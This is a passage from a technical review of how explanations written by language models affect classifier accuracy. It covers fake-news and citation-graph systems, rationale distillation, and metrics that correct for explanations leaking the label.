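In *Explanations explained*, Zaninello, Dessì and colleagues (2025) proposed that explanations help by supplying implicit knowledge, or relevant information that the input leaves unstated. In one item, the context is that The Police are an English rock band, and the question is whether the band's members could perform lawful arrests. Answering requires the unstated fact that musicians have no police powers.

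Three language models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, served as both explainers and classifiers. None had been trained for the tasks. The models read 800 items from each of four datasets: e-SNLI, StrategyQA, e-CARE (whether one event causes another) and e-RTE-3-it (NLI in Italian). The explainers were again given the correct label, and wrote "why" explanations for it and "counterfactual" explanations against it. A program then replaced label words with "XXX" in both the generated and the human explanations.

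The table gives accuracy averaged over the three classifiers.

| Explanation | e-SNLI (%) | StrategyQA (%) | e-CARE (%) | e-RTE-3-it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 57 | 50 | 47 |
| Human | 61 | 64 | 59 | 50 |
| Why, Llama | 64 | 69 | 75 | 66 |
| Why, Gemma | 83 | 65 | 68 | 58 |
| Why, DeepSeek | 95 | 85 | 89 | 67 |
| Counterfactual, Llama | 42 | 53 | 52 | 34 |
| Counterfactual, Gemma | 42 | 54 | 51 | 28 |
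| Counterfactual, DeepSeek | 60 | 49 | 61 | 20 |

Here untrained language models gained from generated explanations, and every set of "why" explanations helped more than the human text. This is further evidence that a language model can use an explanation without training, provided it makes clear which label it supports.

The masked explanations often still revealed the answer. For one e-CARE item, DeepSeek's masked explanation included "it can be inferred that Sentence 1 is the XXX of Sentence 2". The classifier had to decide whether the first sentence is the cause of the second, so the missing word is obviously "cause" and the answer is yes.

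The baselines were also weak. DeepSeek scored 34% on e-SNLI without explanations, which is no better than guessing among three labels. The test used whichever label the model rated most probable as its immediate answer, so a model trained to reason first could not do so. Its accuracy stayed at 34% with human explanations but rose to 96% with explanations it had generated itself.

To measure implicit knowledge, Zaninello and colleagues compared three scores. The one that best tracked accuracy was causal strength:

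CS = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · |cos(cᵢ, eⱼ)|

Here cᵢ and eⱼ are vectors for the words of a cause text and an effect text, cos measures how closely two vectors align, and the weights aᵢⱼ, which add up to 1, are larger for the word pairs that matter most. The researchers joined the explanation to either the first or the second sentence of the item, whichever gave the higher score. Across the four datasets, the score's correlation with accuracy over all classifiers ranged from 0.54 to 0.90, compared with 0.18 to 0.36 for plain similarity between explanation and input.

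These correlations are weak evidence that knowledge makes the explanations helpful. "Why" explanations support the right label and counterfactual ones oppose it, so any score that differs between the two kinds will correlate with accuracy. On e-CARE, human explanations had the highest causal strength (0.85) but raised accuracy only to 59%, while DeepSeek's "why" explanations scored 0.73 and raised it to 89%.

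DeepSeek's counterfactual explanations also raised accuracy on e-SNLI and e-CARE, although they were meant to mislead. In some of the helpful ones that the researchers examined, DeepSeek had refused to defend the wrong label. In others, it had started with long reasoning about the item and reached the length limit before it could defend that label.

### Passing a reasoning model's text to another model

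In several studies from 2026, the model writing the explanation had to work out the answer itself, as it would in practice. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used sentence pairs on which people often disagree, each labelled by 100 crowd workers. Seven open reasoning models wrote out their reasoning, and each model then answered using the reasoning of every other model.

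The classifiers followed the text almost completely. For pairs drawn from SNLI, the choice of explainer accounted for 98.6% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of classifier for 0.2%. The variation was small, though. The seven models scored between 54.5% and 76.6% when answering immediately and between 75.0% and 77.8% after their own reasoning. A weak classifier could therefore gain 20 points from another model's text and nearly as much from its own.

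Following the text can also make a classifier less accurate. On pairs from MNLI, reasoning lowered the accuracy of five of the seven models, including Seed-OSS 36B, which fell from 70.5% to 61.4%. Classifiers that read the same text ended up with nearly the same accuracy, so a model that scored 73.4% by answering immediately would probably also fall to about 61% if it read Seed's reasoning.

Most of the influence came from the end of the text. When Chen and colleagues removed the last tenth, the choice of explainer accounted for only 43.9% of the variation on SNLI. They attribute the larger share with the full text to the explicit conclusion that usually ends the reasoning. A classifier that repeats this conclusion is using the explainer's label rather than its reasons.

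In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which an explainer's text becomes useful. On one of their tests, a set of exam questions with up to ten choices called MMLU-Pro, three explainers scored between 75.6% and 83.2%, and four weaker classifiers scored between 40.7% and 63.4% with their own reasoning. After reading an explainer's full text, the classifiers came within half a percentage point of that explainer's accuracy on average. As in Pal and colleagues' experiment, they matched the stronger model but did not overtake it.

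Cheng and colleagues then revealed the text a tenth at a time and made the classifiers answer without further reasoning. In 64.4% of cases on MMLU-Pro, a classifier gave the right answer before the text had stated it, compared with only 5.5% on competition mathematics. But the MMLU-Pro figure overstates the value of partial reasoning, because the classifiers could answer some of the questions without seeing any of the text.

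The benefit of generated explanations depends heavily on the classifier. In *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) gave seven classifiers reasoning written by four explainers. On CommonsenseQA, they selected 602 questions that all four explainers had answered correctly.

| Classifier | Correct without text, of 602 | Share of its errors fixed by the text | Questions gained |
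|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 457 | 68% | about 99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 563 | 61% | about 24 |

The larger classifier gained about 4 points and the smaller one about 16, mainly because the larger one had fewer errors to fix. Both figures are optimistic because the explainers were right about every selected question, and because the measure does not count correct answers that became wrong once the classifier was given the text. When the classifiers were given reasoning with a deliberate error, more than a quarter of their correct answers became wrong.

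Some apparent gains may have nothing to do with reasoning. Gemma 3 12B answered only 50 of 757 science questions correctly on its own, far fewer than expected from guessing among four choices, while the much smaller Gemma 2 2B got 524 right. The added text fixed 95% of Gemma 3's errors, but it may mostly have shown the model how to format its answer.

Like the Dhaini study, *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) fine-tuned classifiers on generated text, in this case to grade candidates' answers in short structured interviews. Llama 4 Maverick wrote a justification of up to 150 words and predicted a score, and a smaller model received both along with the candidate's answer. ModernBERT's agreement with the human grades, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.257 to 0.310. Because ModernBERT also received Maverick's score, the written reasons may have contributed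 little to the gain. The researchers called their results mixed and warned that the justifications might confuse the other classifier, Llama 3.1 8B.

### The no-explanation baseline for current models

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) tests models with and without this reasoning on sorting astronomical observations into five classes. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen3.5 model by 7 to 12 points. It produced no measurable gain for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and lowered the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter one. The weakest models therefore benefited least from writing their own explanations, although they have the most to gain from being given someone else's.

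A model asked to classify without an explanation may write one anyway, which makes it harder to say what counts as a classifier without an explanation. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) examined 20 published comparisons between reasoning and direct answers. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in writing when it was supposed to answer directly. The researchers then tested 36 models both by asking for the answer alone and by starting the answer for the model and cutting it off after a few words. For the most accurate model, reasoning added 2.7 points compared with asking for the answer alone, but 16.0 points compared with forcing it.

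An explain-then-classify experiment with such a model could therefore show a small or a large gain from the same explanations, depending on how the researchers obtain the baseline. Users can no longer switch off reasoning in the latest flagship models, so unless researchers force an immediate answer, the baseline already includes an explanation written by the classifier itself.

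## Fake-news and graph classifiers that read explanations, and versions that drop them

Generating an explanation for every new item takes time and money, so an applied system has to gain enough accuracy to justify this. Two systems from 2023, ARG and TAPE, use a large language model's explanations as extra features for a smaller classifier. Their datasets have no human explanations, so there is no oracle result for calculating headroom or a recovered share. The useful comparison is between the large model alone, the small classifier alone and the two together.

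### ARG: learning which rationale to trust

Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Bad Actor, Good Advisor*, tested GPT-3.5 and a fine-tuned BERT on telling real news items from fake ones. The test sets had 1,951 Chinese and 1,258 English items, all more recent than the training data. GPT-3.5 did worse than BERT with all four prompts, including two with instructions to reason before answering. Hu and colleagues then built ARG (adaptive rationale guidance), which gives BERT the news item and two of GPT-3.5's rationales.

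| System | Chinese, accuracy (%) | Chinese, macro F1 | English, accuracy (%) | English, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, best prompt | 73.4 | 72.5 | 81.3 | 70.2 |
| BERT | 75.4 | 75.3 | 86.2 | 76.5 |
| BERT with rationales simply added | 76.9 | 76.7 | 87.0 | 77.7 |
| ARG | 78.6 | 78.4 | 87.8 | 79.0 |
| ARG-D, which reads no rationales | 77.2 | 77.1 | 87.0 | 77.8 |

ARG correctly labelled about 62 more Chinese items and 20 more English items than BERT alone. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the English items is misleadingly high, because 81% of them are real and a system that labelled everything real would be just as accurate.

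One of the two rationales covers how the item is written, such as the panicky tone of a warning that nearly all of this year's cherries have maggots, and the other covers whether the story is plausible. Hu and colleagues left out fact-checking because GPT-3.5 was unreliable when it used its memory of facts. For example, it accepted a false report that people in China could now marry at 18, and wrote that Chinese law allowed it.

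One BERT encodes the news item and another encodes the rationales. Attention layers then relate each rationale to the item, which gives a vector x for the item, t for the rationale about its writing and c for the one about plausibility. ARG classifies the sum

f = a₁·x + a₂·w_t·t + a₃·w_c·c,

where the three a's are the same for every item, while w_t and w_c are weights that the network calculates afresh for each one. ARG can therefore rely on a rationale for one item and mostly disregard it for the next.

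Two extra training tasks are meant to help ARG do this. It learns to predict from the rationale which verdict GPT-3.5 gave and whether that verdict was correct. Because there are only two labels, these two facts determine the true label, so the two tasks together largely repeat the main one. Dropping the correctness task lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points in Chinese and 0.5 in English. Dropping the verdict task lowered it by 1.2 points in Chinese but raised it by 0.2 in English.

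There is some evidence that ARG uses the rationales. Among the items that ARG got right and BERT got wrong, GPT-3.5 had given the right verdict in at least one of its two rationales about 80% of the time. The published scores imply that this share was only about 63% across all of BERT's errors on the Chinese items. But ARG could get the same benefit from the verdicts alone, and no experiment gave BERT GPT-3.5's verdicts without the reasons.

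Hu and colleagues also estimated how much better a combination could do by counting an item as correct if BERT or either of GPT-3.5's two verdicts was right. This "oracle voting" scored 90.8 in Chinese and 87.8 in English (macro F1), which they took as a sign of room for improvement. These scores are a poor guide, however, because three coin tosses would include a right answer 87.5% of the time and would score about 87 and 82 on these test sets by the same rule.

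### TAPE: separate features for the explanation and the label

*Harnessing Explanations* (He, Bresson and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAPE ("title, abstract, prediction and explanation"). TAPE classifies papers in a citation graph, where each paper is a node and each citation is a link. A graph neural network predicts each paper's category from that paper's features and those of the papers it is linked to. The main dataset has 169,343 computer science papers in 40 categories.

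GPT-3.5 reads the title and abstract, lists five likely categories in order and gives its reasons. TAPE turns this into three sets of features:

- One DeBERTa model, fine-tuned to predict the category from the title and abstract, produces a vector for that text.
- Another DeBERTa, fine-tuned on the explanations, produces a vector for GPT-3.5's reasons.
- The ranked list of categories becomes a vector directly, without a language model.

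TAPE trains a separate graph network on each set of features and averages the three predictions. The table gives accuracy for three kinds of graph network, using each set alone and in combination.

| Features | GCN (%) | GraphSAGE (%) | RevGAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 74.98 | 74.20 | 75.04 |
| Explanation | 74.60 | 75.35 | 75.29 |
| Predicted labels | 74.00 | 75.24 | 75.19 |
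| Title, abstract and predicted labels | 75.06 | 75.28 | 76.93 |
| Title, abstract and explanation | 75.19 | 76.05 | 76.86 |
| Explanation and predicted labels | 74.71 | 74.33 | 76.56 |
| All three | 75.20 | 76.72 | 77.50 |

When the system already has the title, abstract and predicted labels, adding the explanation raises accuracy by 0.14, 1.44 and 0.57 points. These small gains may not come from the reasons it gives. Averaging three networks usually beats averaging two, and no control used a third network that repeated one of the others. The explanation also names the predicted categories, so its features partly duplicate the labels. GraphSAGE did worse with the explanation and labels together than with either alone, which suggests that differences of about a point are not reliable here.

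The best evidence that the explanations help comes from DeBERTa without the graph, which scored 74.3% from the explanations alone and 73.6% from the titles and abstracts. GPT-3.5's own first choice was right 73.5% of the time. A rationale-only pipeline rarely beats both the ordinary classifier and the explainer, though this one did so by less than a point. It probably did better because GPT-3.5 discusses several candidate categories, and DeBERTa can learn from the training labels which of them authors and moderators tend to choose.

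Explanations can also state knowledge that a small model lacks. For one paper in a set of diabetes papers, GPT-3.5 explained that MKR mice are a common animal model of type 2 diabetes. The graph network that used this explanation chose the right category, while the one that used the title and abstract did not.

Explanations may be most useful when the explainer's labels are poor. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Learning on Graphs* (2023), an independent test of TAPE, found that the usefulness of the predicted labels varied with the large model's accuracy, while that of the explanations was more consistent across datasets. When He and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with Llama 2 13B, the explainer's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 44.2%, but TAPE's fell only from 77.5% to 76.2%. Much of this stability must come from the unchanged title and abstract.

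He and colleagues also prove a condition under which an explanation E must help. Let Z be the small model's vector for the text, Z_L the large model's vector, and H(y|Z) the uncertainty about the label y that remains once Z is known. Suppose that E leaves an uncertainty of ε about Z_L, and that adding Z_L to Z would reduce the uncertainty about y by ε′. Then

H(y|Z,E) ≤ H(y|Z,Z_L) + H(Z_L|E) = H(y|Z) − ε′ + ε,

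so E helps whenever ε′ is larger than ε. This is compatible with the data processing inequality, because Z is a summary that may have lost information from the text. But the condition is extremely demanding. With 40 categories, ε′ can't exceed log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits, so a short explanation would have to determine the large model's entire vector to within 5.3 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't explain TAPE's results.

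### Training with explanations, testing without them

If an explanation contains no information beyond the input, a classifier could in principle learn to do without it. ARG-D, a version of ARG that tries this, starts from ARG's trained news encoder and classifier and adds a small network that learns to reproduce ARG's combined vector f from the news item alone. It kept 1.8 points of ARG's 3.2-point gain in Chinese and 0.8 points of its 1.6-point gain in English. It was about as accurate as the simpler system that reads the rationales at test time (77.2% and 76.9% in Chinese, 87.0% for both in English).

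Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, add explanations to the training of a single language model. One output, the classification head, predicts the label from the model's internal state at the last word of the input. During training only, a reasoning head also learns to continue the input with a rationale by Gemini 2.5 Flash and the correct label. The model reads from left to right, so its state at the end of the input can't depend on the rationale that follows. Training minimizes

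loss = β × (label loss) + α × (text loss),

and at test time the reasoning head is switched off. Any benefit must therefore come from changes to the weights that both heads share.

The average score on seven language-understanding tasks rose for all four models tested, by between 0.6 and 4.2 points. The researchers also changed the training text for two of the models:

| Text that follows the input in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
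|---|---|---|
| None (classification head only) | 86.3 | 77.3 |
| Correct label | 86.0 | 78.4 |
| Rationale and correct label | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Mismatched rationale and correct label | 82.5 | 65.1 |
| Mismatched rationale and mismatched label | 45.1 | 44.6 |

Rationales added 1.5 and 3.1 points over the label alone, and mismatched ones did serious harm, so the content evidently matters, although each figure comes from a single run. The largest individual gain was on COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. There the 3B model rose from 72.2% to 89.2% with rationales, but it rose further, to 91.4%, with the label alone.

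*Regularization Through Reasoning* reached a different conclusion about irrelevant text. Its researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and relevance, using ratings and explanations from other models. Adding explanations to the training targets lowered the error in all 18 combinations of dataset and rating. On 500 conversations rated by people, a model trained on mixed data had a mean squared error of 0.0117 for naturalness with explanations and 0.0175 without. The error for completeness barely improved, at 0.0147 with explanations and 0.0151 without.

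The researchers then replaced the explanations with random words. Ordinary dictionary words helped little. Words drawn from the real explanations did better than no explanation, particularly when they came from explanations of the same rating, but coherent explanations did best. They suggest that the extra text works like noise that prevents overfitting, because the error of models trained on ratings alone often began to rise after one pass through the data, while the error of those trained with explanations stayed stable.

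The two kinds of scrambling differ. A mismatched rationale is a coherent argument about the wrong example, so a model that learns to produce it learns false associations. Random words make no argument, but those drawn from explanations of the same rating still carry information about the label. Wadhwa and colleagues found that shuffling a rationale's words did little harm when the rationale came after the label, and that a few key words gave as large a gain as the full rationale. These results suggest that training text helps mainly by linking relevant words to the right example and need not be a readable argument.

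A rationale can also influence training without appearing in the training text. In Yoo, Zhang and Cao (2025), in *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLM-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification*, a large model labels and explains each patent, but the small classifier reads only the patent. The explanation determines how much that patent counts in training:

trust = (consistency + alignment + agreement) / 3

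Consistency measures how similar several explanations of the same patent are. Alignment compares the explanation with the definition of the assigned category, and agreement measures whether another language model judges that the explanation fits the label. The method multiplies each patent's loss by its trust score and leaves out patents below a threshold. The best result was a 38.7% relative improvement in macro F1. But a low score may indicate a difficult patent as well as a bad explanation, so the filter could also remove the examples the classifier would learn most from.

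### When writing a rationale lowers accuracy

These gains contrast with the results in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025). Zhu, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 18 tasks with and without rationales written by GPT-3.5, keeping only rationales that led to the correct answer. The rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of the four sets of maths problems, and also raised it on two sets of science questions. They lowered accuracy on 11 of the other 12 tasks, which included sentiment classification, topic classification and NLI.

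Unlike the Dual-Head model, this model has to write a rationale before it answers at test time, so a bad rationale can lead to a wrong answer. In 100 cases where only the model trained with rationales was wrong, 57 rationales were illogical, 18 missed the point and 23 merely restated the problem. For example, given a news item about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference, the model wrote about the company's decisions and chose "business" instead of "science and technology".

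A control experiment supports this account. When Zhu and colleagues replaced each rationale with meaningless markers of equal length, accuracy returned to about the level of training on labels alone. The drop therefore came from the content of the rationales, not their added length.

The researchers also fitted a line that predicts the change from a model's accuracy without rationales, A, where 1 means 100%:

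change in accuracy ≈ 0.673 − 0.803 × A

The paper prints a plus sign in place of the minus, but a plus sign would predict a large gain on every task. With the minus sign, rationales stop helping at an accuracy of about 84%. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a model that is already 95% accurate can gain at most 5 points but could lose many more.

Training with rationales also brought models' confidence closer to their accuracy on the harder tasks. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed as the model's confidence. On the four maths sets and one of the science sets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.51 for models trained on labels alone and 0.06 for those trained with rationales. The label-only models tended to repeat the same wrong answer, so high agreement among their answers did not indicate that they were right.

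### Accuracy, cost and readability

The table compares each method with a similar model that uses no explanations. The studies use different tasks and models, so the gains can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Change in accuracy or average score (points) | Extra cost for each new item | Text a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARG | +3.2 Chinese, +1.6 English | two GPT-3.5 rationales | both rationales |
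| ARG-D | +1.8 Chinese, +0.8 English | a small added network | none |
| TAPE with RevGAT | +2.5 | one GPT-3.5 answer | ranked labels and reasons |
| Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation | +0.6 to +4.2 | none | none |
| Rationale before the answer, Zhu and colleagues | over +40 on maths, negative on 11 of 18 tasks | a full written rationale | the rationale |

Generating explanations can be cheap but slow. He and colleagues estimated that GPT-3.5 could process all 169,343 papers for about $128, or less than a tenth of a cent each, which is cheap for a collection that needs labelling once. But Xu and colleagues found that their classifier handled 96 to 142 times as many items per second as the same models did when they wrote out their reasoning. For Zhu and colleagues' 7B model, the time per item rose from 0.12 seconds to about 40. In *FactGuard*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list the cost of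 running large models as one obstacle to using them against fake news.

A system can also use explanations only for the items it classifies with low confidence. Hu and colleagues used ARG-D by default and passed the 23% of items on which it was least confident to ARG. This matched the macro F1 of using ARG for everything (78.4 on the Chinese items), so rationales for the other 77% of items had added nothing to the overall score.

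Alderete and colleagues' 2026 results for prompt safety also support leaving explanations out of the test-time input when accuracy is the only aim. But CAGE's gain from using explanations only in training was small and may have been due to chance. Researchers also continue to study classifiers that read explanations, as in *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (2026).

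One reason to keep the explanations is that people can read them, but in ARG and TAPE they don't reliably show how the classifier reached its decision. ARG combines the rationales with its own analysis of the news item, and TAPE averages the predictions of three networks, only one of which uses the explanation. In about a fifth of the cases where ARG corrected one of BERT's errors, both of GPT-3.5's verdicts were wrong, so a reader would find two rationales against ARG's correct label.

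## What a gold explanation gives away: testing the upper bound

Gold explanations can raise a classifier's accuracy in three ways. They may provide a reasoning step that the classifier would have missed, supply a fact that it lacks, or reveal the label. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe accuracy with gold rationales as an upper bound for their pipelines. Whether any explainer could come close to that bound depends on how much of the gain comes from revealing the label.

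Human explanations differ in what they supply. The e-SNLI explanation that holding a stick means using one's hands supplies a step of reasoning. One CoS-E explanation supplies a fact, "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it", which the reader still has to apply to a question about a basketball. For a question about where to find a cheap book, the whole explanation is "discount shop retail shop", which only rewords the answer, "discount store".

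### How the label gets into the text

An explanation gives away the answer most directly by naming it. Sun and colleagues asked people to judge explanations of 120 commonsense questions, and the raters thought 83% of those from ECQA and 43% of those from CoS-E leaked the answer. In a second test, people who saw only the ECQA explanation picked the right answer for 78 of 100 questions.

Wording typical of one label can also give the label away. One e-SNLI premise has a woman standing behind a child on a swing, and the hypothesis is that a mother is playing with her daughter. The explanation is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." The reasoning is sound, but annotators usually explain neutral pairs with "does not imply", so a trained classifier can predict neutral from that phrase alone. FLamE's classifier probably used such cues.

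The order of sentences can also leak the answer. Sun and colleagues noticed that ECQA explanations always begin with the correct option. T5 scored 97.8% with these explanations in their original order, but only 76.3% when the researchers shuffled the sentences at test time. However, a T5 trained on shuffled explanations scored 96.6% on shuffled ones, so it must have learned other cues to the answer.

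The writer's knowledge of the label is harder to remove, because it isn't confined to a particular word or pattern. One ECQA question asks where adults use glue sticks, and the choices include "classroom", "at school" and "office". The dataset's answer is "office", which the annotator justified by writing "Adults don't go to classroom and school". This is false, but it settles a question that the input leaves open. Such questions may be common. Three of the researchers who proposed leakage-adjusted simulatability (Hase and colleagues) labelled a sample themselves and matched the dataset on only 70% of SNLI pairs and 72% of commonsense questions. They had chosen the sample to balance several kinds of explanation, so it may have been harder than average.

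An explanation can be good and still leak the label. Hase and colleagues point out that good explanations often make their conclusion obvious, and people in their survey rated explanations higher when a model could recover the label from them. But leaks are a problem for the experimenter, who wants to know how much a better explainer could add.

### Where the gain on CoS-E comes from

Sun and colleagues sorted the five-choice CoS-E explanations by hand and showed which kinds help. For each kind, the table gives the accuracy of a T5 trained on human explanations.

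| Human explanation | Questions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the answer and adds knowledge | 82 | 97.6 |
| Leaks the answer only | 547 | 96.3 |
| Adds knowledge only | 59 | 71.2 |
| Neither | 533 | 58.0 |

T5 scored 57.0% on the whole set without explanations. If its accuracy without them was about the same in each row, explanations that leak the answer account for roughly 249 of the 262 additional correct answers, or 95%. Explanations that add knowledge without leaking the answer account for about eight.

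Sun and colleagues argue that knowledge helps even without leakage. They report that training T5 with 5% of the explanations gave a relative gain of 47% on the 59 questions in the third row. But their baseline was a T5 that received explanations without having been trained on them, which lowers accuracy. The trained model scored 59.9% on these questions, barely above the 57.0% that T5 scored overall without explanations.

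QuaRTz gives better evidence that facts alone can help. Each of its two-choice questions comes with a general statement that doesn't reveal the answer. One question asks whether a box of feathers is lighter or heavier than a box of bricks, and the statement is that a given volume of a denser substance weighs more. The reader still has to know that bricks are denser than feathers. T5 scored 70.9% without these statements and 81.5% with them in both training and testing.

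### Averaging over leaking and non-leaking explanations

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a system's output. The simplest way to score an explanation is to measure how much it improves those predictions, but an explanation that just states the label then scores highest. In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) even require measures of consistency between explanation and label to give their highest score to the label itself. A measure of the reasons an explanation gives therefore needs some correction for label leakage.

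Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), by Hase and colleagues, uses a T5 model as the observer. It predicts each label three times: from the input, from the explanation, and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer gets the label right from the explanation alone. The researchers then calculate the gain from adding the explanation to the input, separately for leaking and non-leaking items, and average the two gains with equal weight:

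LAS = ½ × (gain on leaking items + gain on non-leaking items)

Here is an invented example with 100 items.

| Explanation | Items | Right from the input | Right from both | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 72 | 90 | +20 |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 6 | 5 | −10 |

Overall accuracy rises 17 points, from 78% to 95%, but LAS is only (20 − 10) / 2 = 5. The score can also be unstable. If the observer had got one more of the ten non-leaking items right, LAS would have doubled to 10.

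By the observer's test, about 85% of the human explanations in three-choice CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI gave away the label, so half of the e-SNLI score depends on the other 3% of items. In the table below, "predicted" is the share of labels that the observer got right from the input and explanation. The labels are the dataset's for human explanations and the ones the system chose, right or wrong, for generated explanations.

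| Source of the explanations | e-SNLI, predicted (%) | e-SNLI, LAS | CoS-E, predicted (%) | CoS-E, LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4 | 4.3 | 90.1 | 14.7 |
| Pipeline with one explanation, as in CAGE | 93.9 | 0.6 | 82.2 | 3.8 |
| Pipeline with one explanation per label | 99.8 | 6.7 | 88.5 | 10.3 |
| Single model that explains its own label | 100.0 | 4.3 | 92.3 | −1.3 |

The pipeline that writes an explanation for every label did about as well as people, given margins of error of 2 to 5 points. The single model's labels were the easiest to predict on CoS-E, but its LAS was about zero, so the observer's success there came largely from leakage. No system's accuracy differed significantly from that of a T5 without explanations. An explanation can therefore help an observer predict a system's label without making the system more accurate.

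The main weakness of LAS is that its leakage test cannot separate an explanation that gives a complete argument from one that simply states the answer. If an explanation contains every reason needed to reach the label, the observer can work out the label from it, and the explanation counts as leaking just as "the answer is B" would. The test also depends on the observer. When the researchers acted as the observer, they agreed with T5 about leakage on 78% of 600 items. In most of the disagreements, they could recover the label and T5 could not.

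### Comparing an explanation with a restatement of the answer

The measure proposed in *REV* asks how much an explanation adds to a sentence that merely combines the question with its answer. For a question about where mushrooms stay fresh, the restatement is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One T5 model predicts the label y from the restatement b, and another predicts it from b and the explanation r. The score is

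REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b).

Suppose the first model gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.60, and the second, which also receives the explanation that cold slows decay, gives it 0.90. With natural logarithms, the score is log(0.90/0.60) ≈ 0.41. An explanation that only repeats the restatement would leave the probability at 0.60 and score zero, and one that supports another answer would score below zero.

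| Dataset | Human | Generated from the correct label | Generated after the model's own label | Generated before the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.584 | 0.560 |
| CoS-E, five choices | 0.242 | 0.405 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| QuaRTz | 1.392 | 1.370 | 1.345 | 1.017 |
| e-SNLI | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

Explanations written before the label had the lowest REV scores on all four datasets. On CoS-E, explanations from a model given the correct label scored higher than those from human annotators, who also had the label, so the gold explanations are not an upper bound there even among explainers who know the answer. People who rated 230 ECQA examples ranked the four sources of explanations in the same order as REV.

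A high REV score does not mean that the label is right. On commonsense questions, the reasoning of two large language models had similar average scores, 0.92 for GPT-3 and 0.99 for LaMDA, although GPT-3 answered 77% correctly and LaMDA 59%. Both models mostly wrote text that supported whatever answer they then gave.

The restatement is also a weak point, because it contains the label. If the first model already gives the correct label a probability of, say, 0.98 from the restatement alone, even a perfect explanation can add only log(1/0.98) ≈ 0.02. This may be why e-SNLI scores so low. The restatement "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach" practically states that the label is entailment. The REV paper instead attributes the low score to the explanations, most of which follow a template for each label. Either cause would produce a low score, so the score can't distinguish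 between them.

### Training the evaluator to ignore leaked cues

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, try to make the evaluator itself insensitive to leaks. Their method has three steps:

1. A small, simple model learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. The words that most influence its predictions are probably leaks, since so simple a model can't follow an argument.
2. A T5 model rewrites those words once for each possible label. "The answer is True" may become "The answer is False", while the rest of the explanation mostly stays the same.
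3. An evaluator trains on all the versions, always with the original correct label. A penalty pushes it towards predictions that work equally well on every version, so it can't rely on the rewritten words.

The score is the average of log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x), where the first probability comes from this evaluator and the second from a model that reads only the input x. If the input-only model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 and the evaluator, which also reads a set of useful facts, gives it 0.70, the score is about 0.15. Adding "The answer is True" to those facts should leave the score unchanged.

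The researchers tested this on StrategyQA, where the human explanation is a list of relevant facts. For a question about Chuck Norris riding a horse, the explanation includes the facts that he is a person and that people can ride horses. The language models in the table were given both the question and the answer when they wrote their explanations. LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks, because the non-leaking group is empty.

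| Explanation | No leakage control | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human facts | 0.121 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Human facts and the answer | 0.673 | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |
| Restatement of question and answer | 0.505 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| GPT-4 | 0.501 | 0.161 | −0.066 | 0.283 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.412 | 0.215 | −0.083 | 0.253 |
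| Llama 2 7B | 0.155 | 0.084 | −0.035 | 0.100 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.102 | 0.027 | −0.013 | 0.061 |

Without any control, a bare answer scores 0.673, close to the 0.693 that an explanation would score if it removed all doubt about an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. RORA cuts the bare answer's score to 0.038 but barely changes the score of the human facts, which suggests that those facts leak very little. GPT-4's explanations lose almost half their score but still score well above the human ones, perhaps because GPT-4 spelled out the reasoning that the lists of facts leave to the reader.

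RORA's scores for single explanations also correlated more strongly with human ratings than REV's did (0.36 compared with 0.05). That correlation is still modest, and RORA does not measure whether an explanation is true.

On five-choice commonsense questions, RORA scored human explanations from ECQA at 1.30 and those from CoS-E at 0.398. The CoS-E score is only slightly above the 0.325 for a restatement of the question and answer. A restatement contains no reasons, so it should score near zero. Its 0.325 is probably leakage that the method missed, and some of the 1.30 for ECQA may be leakage too. The scores also depend on the settings. On StrategyQA, a stricter threshold for identifying leaked words brought the restatement's score down to zero, while too strong a penalty kept the evaluator from using the useful content as well.

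### Using gold rationales as an answer key

A 2026 experiment on A-OKVQA's questions about photographs shows how useful gold rationales can be to a system that does not follow their reasoning at all. In *A-OKVQA*, Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022) collected three rationales per question. They first had the questions and answer choices checked, then asked workers to explain in one or two sentences why a particular answer was correct.

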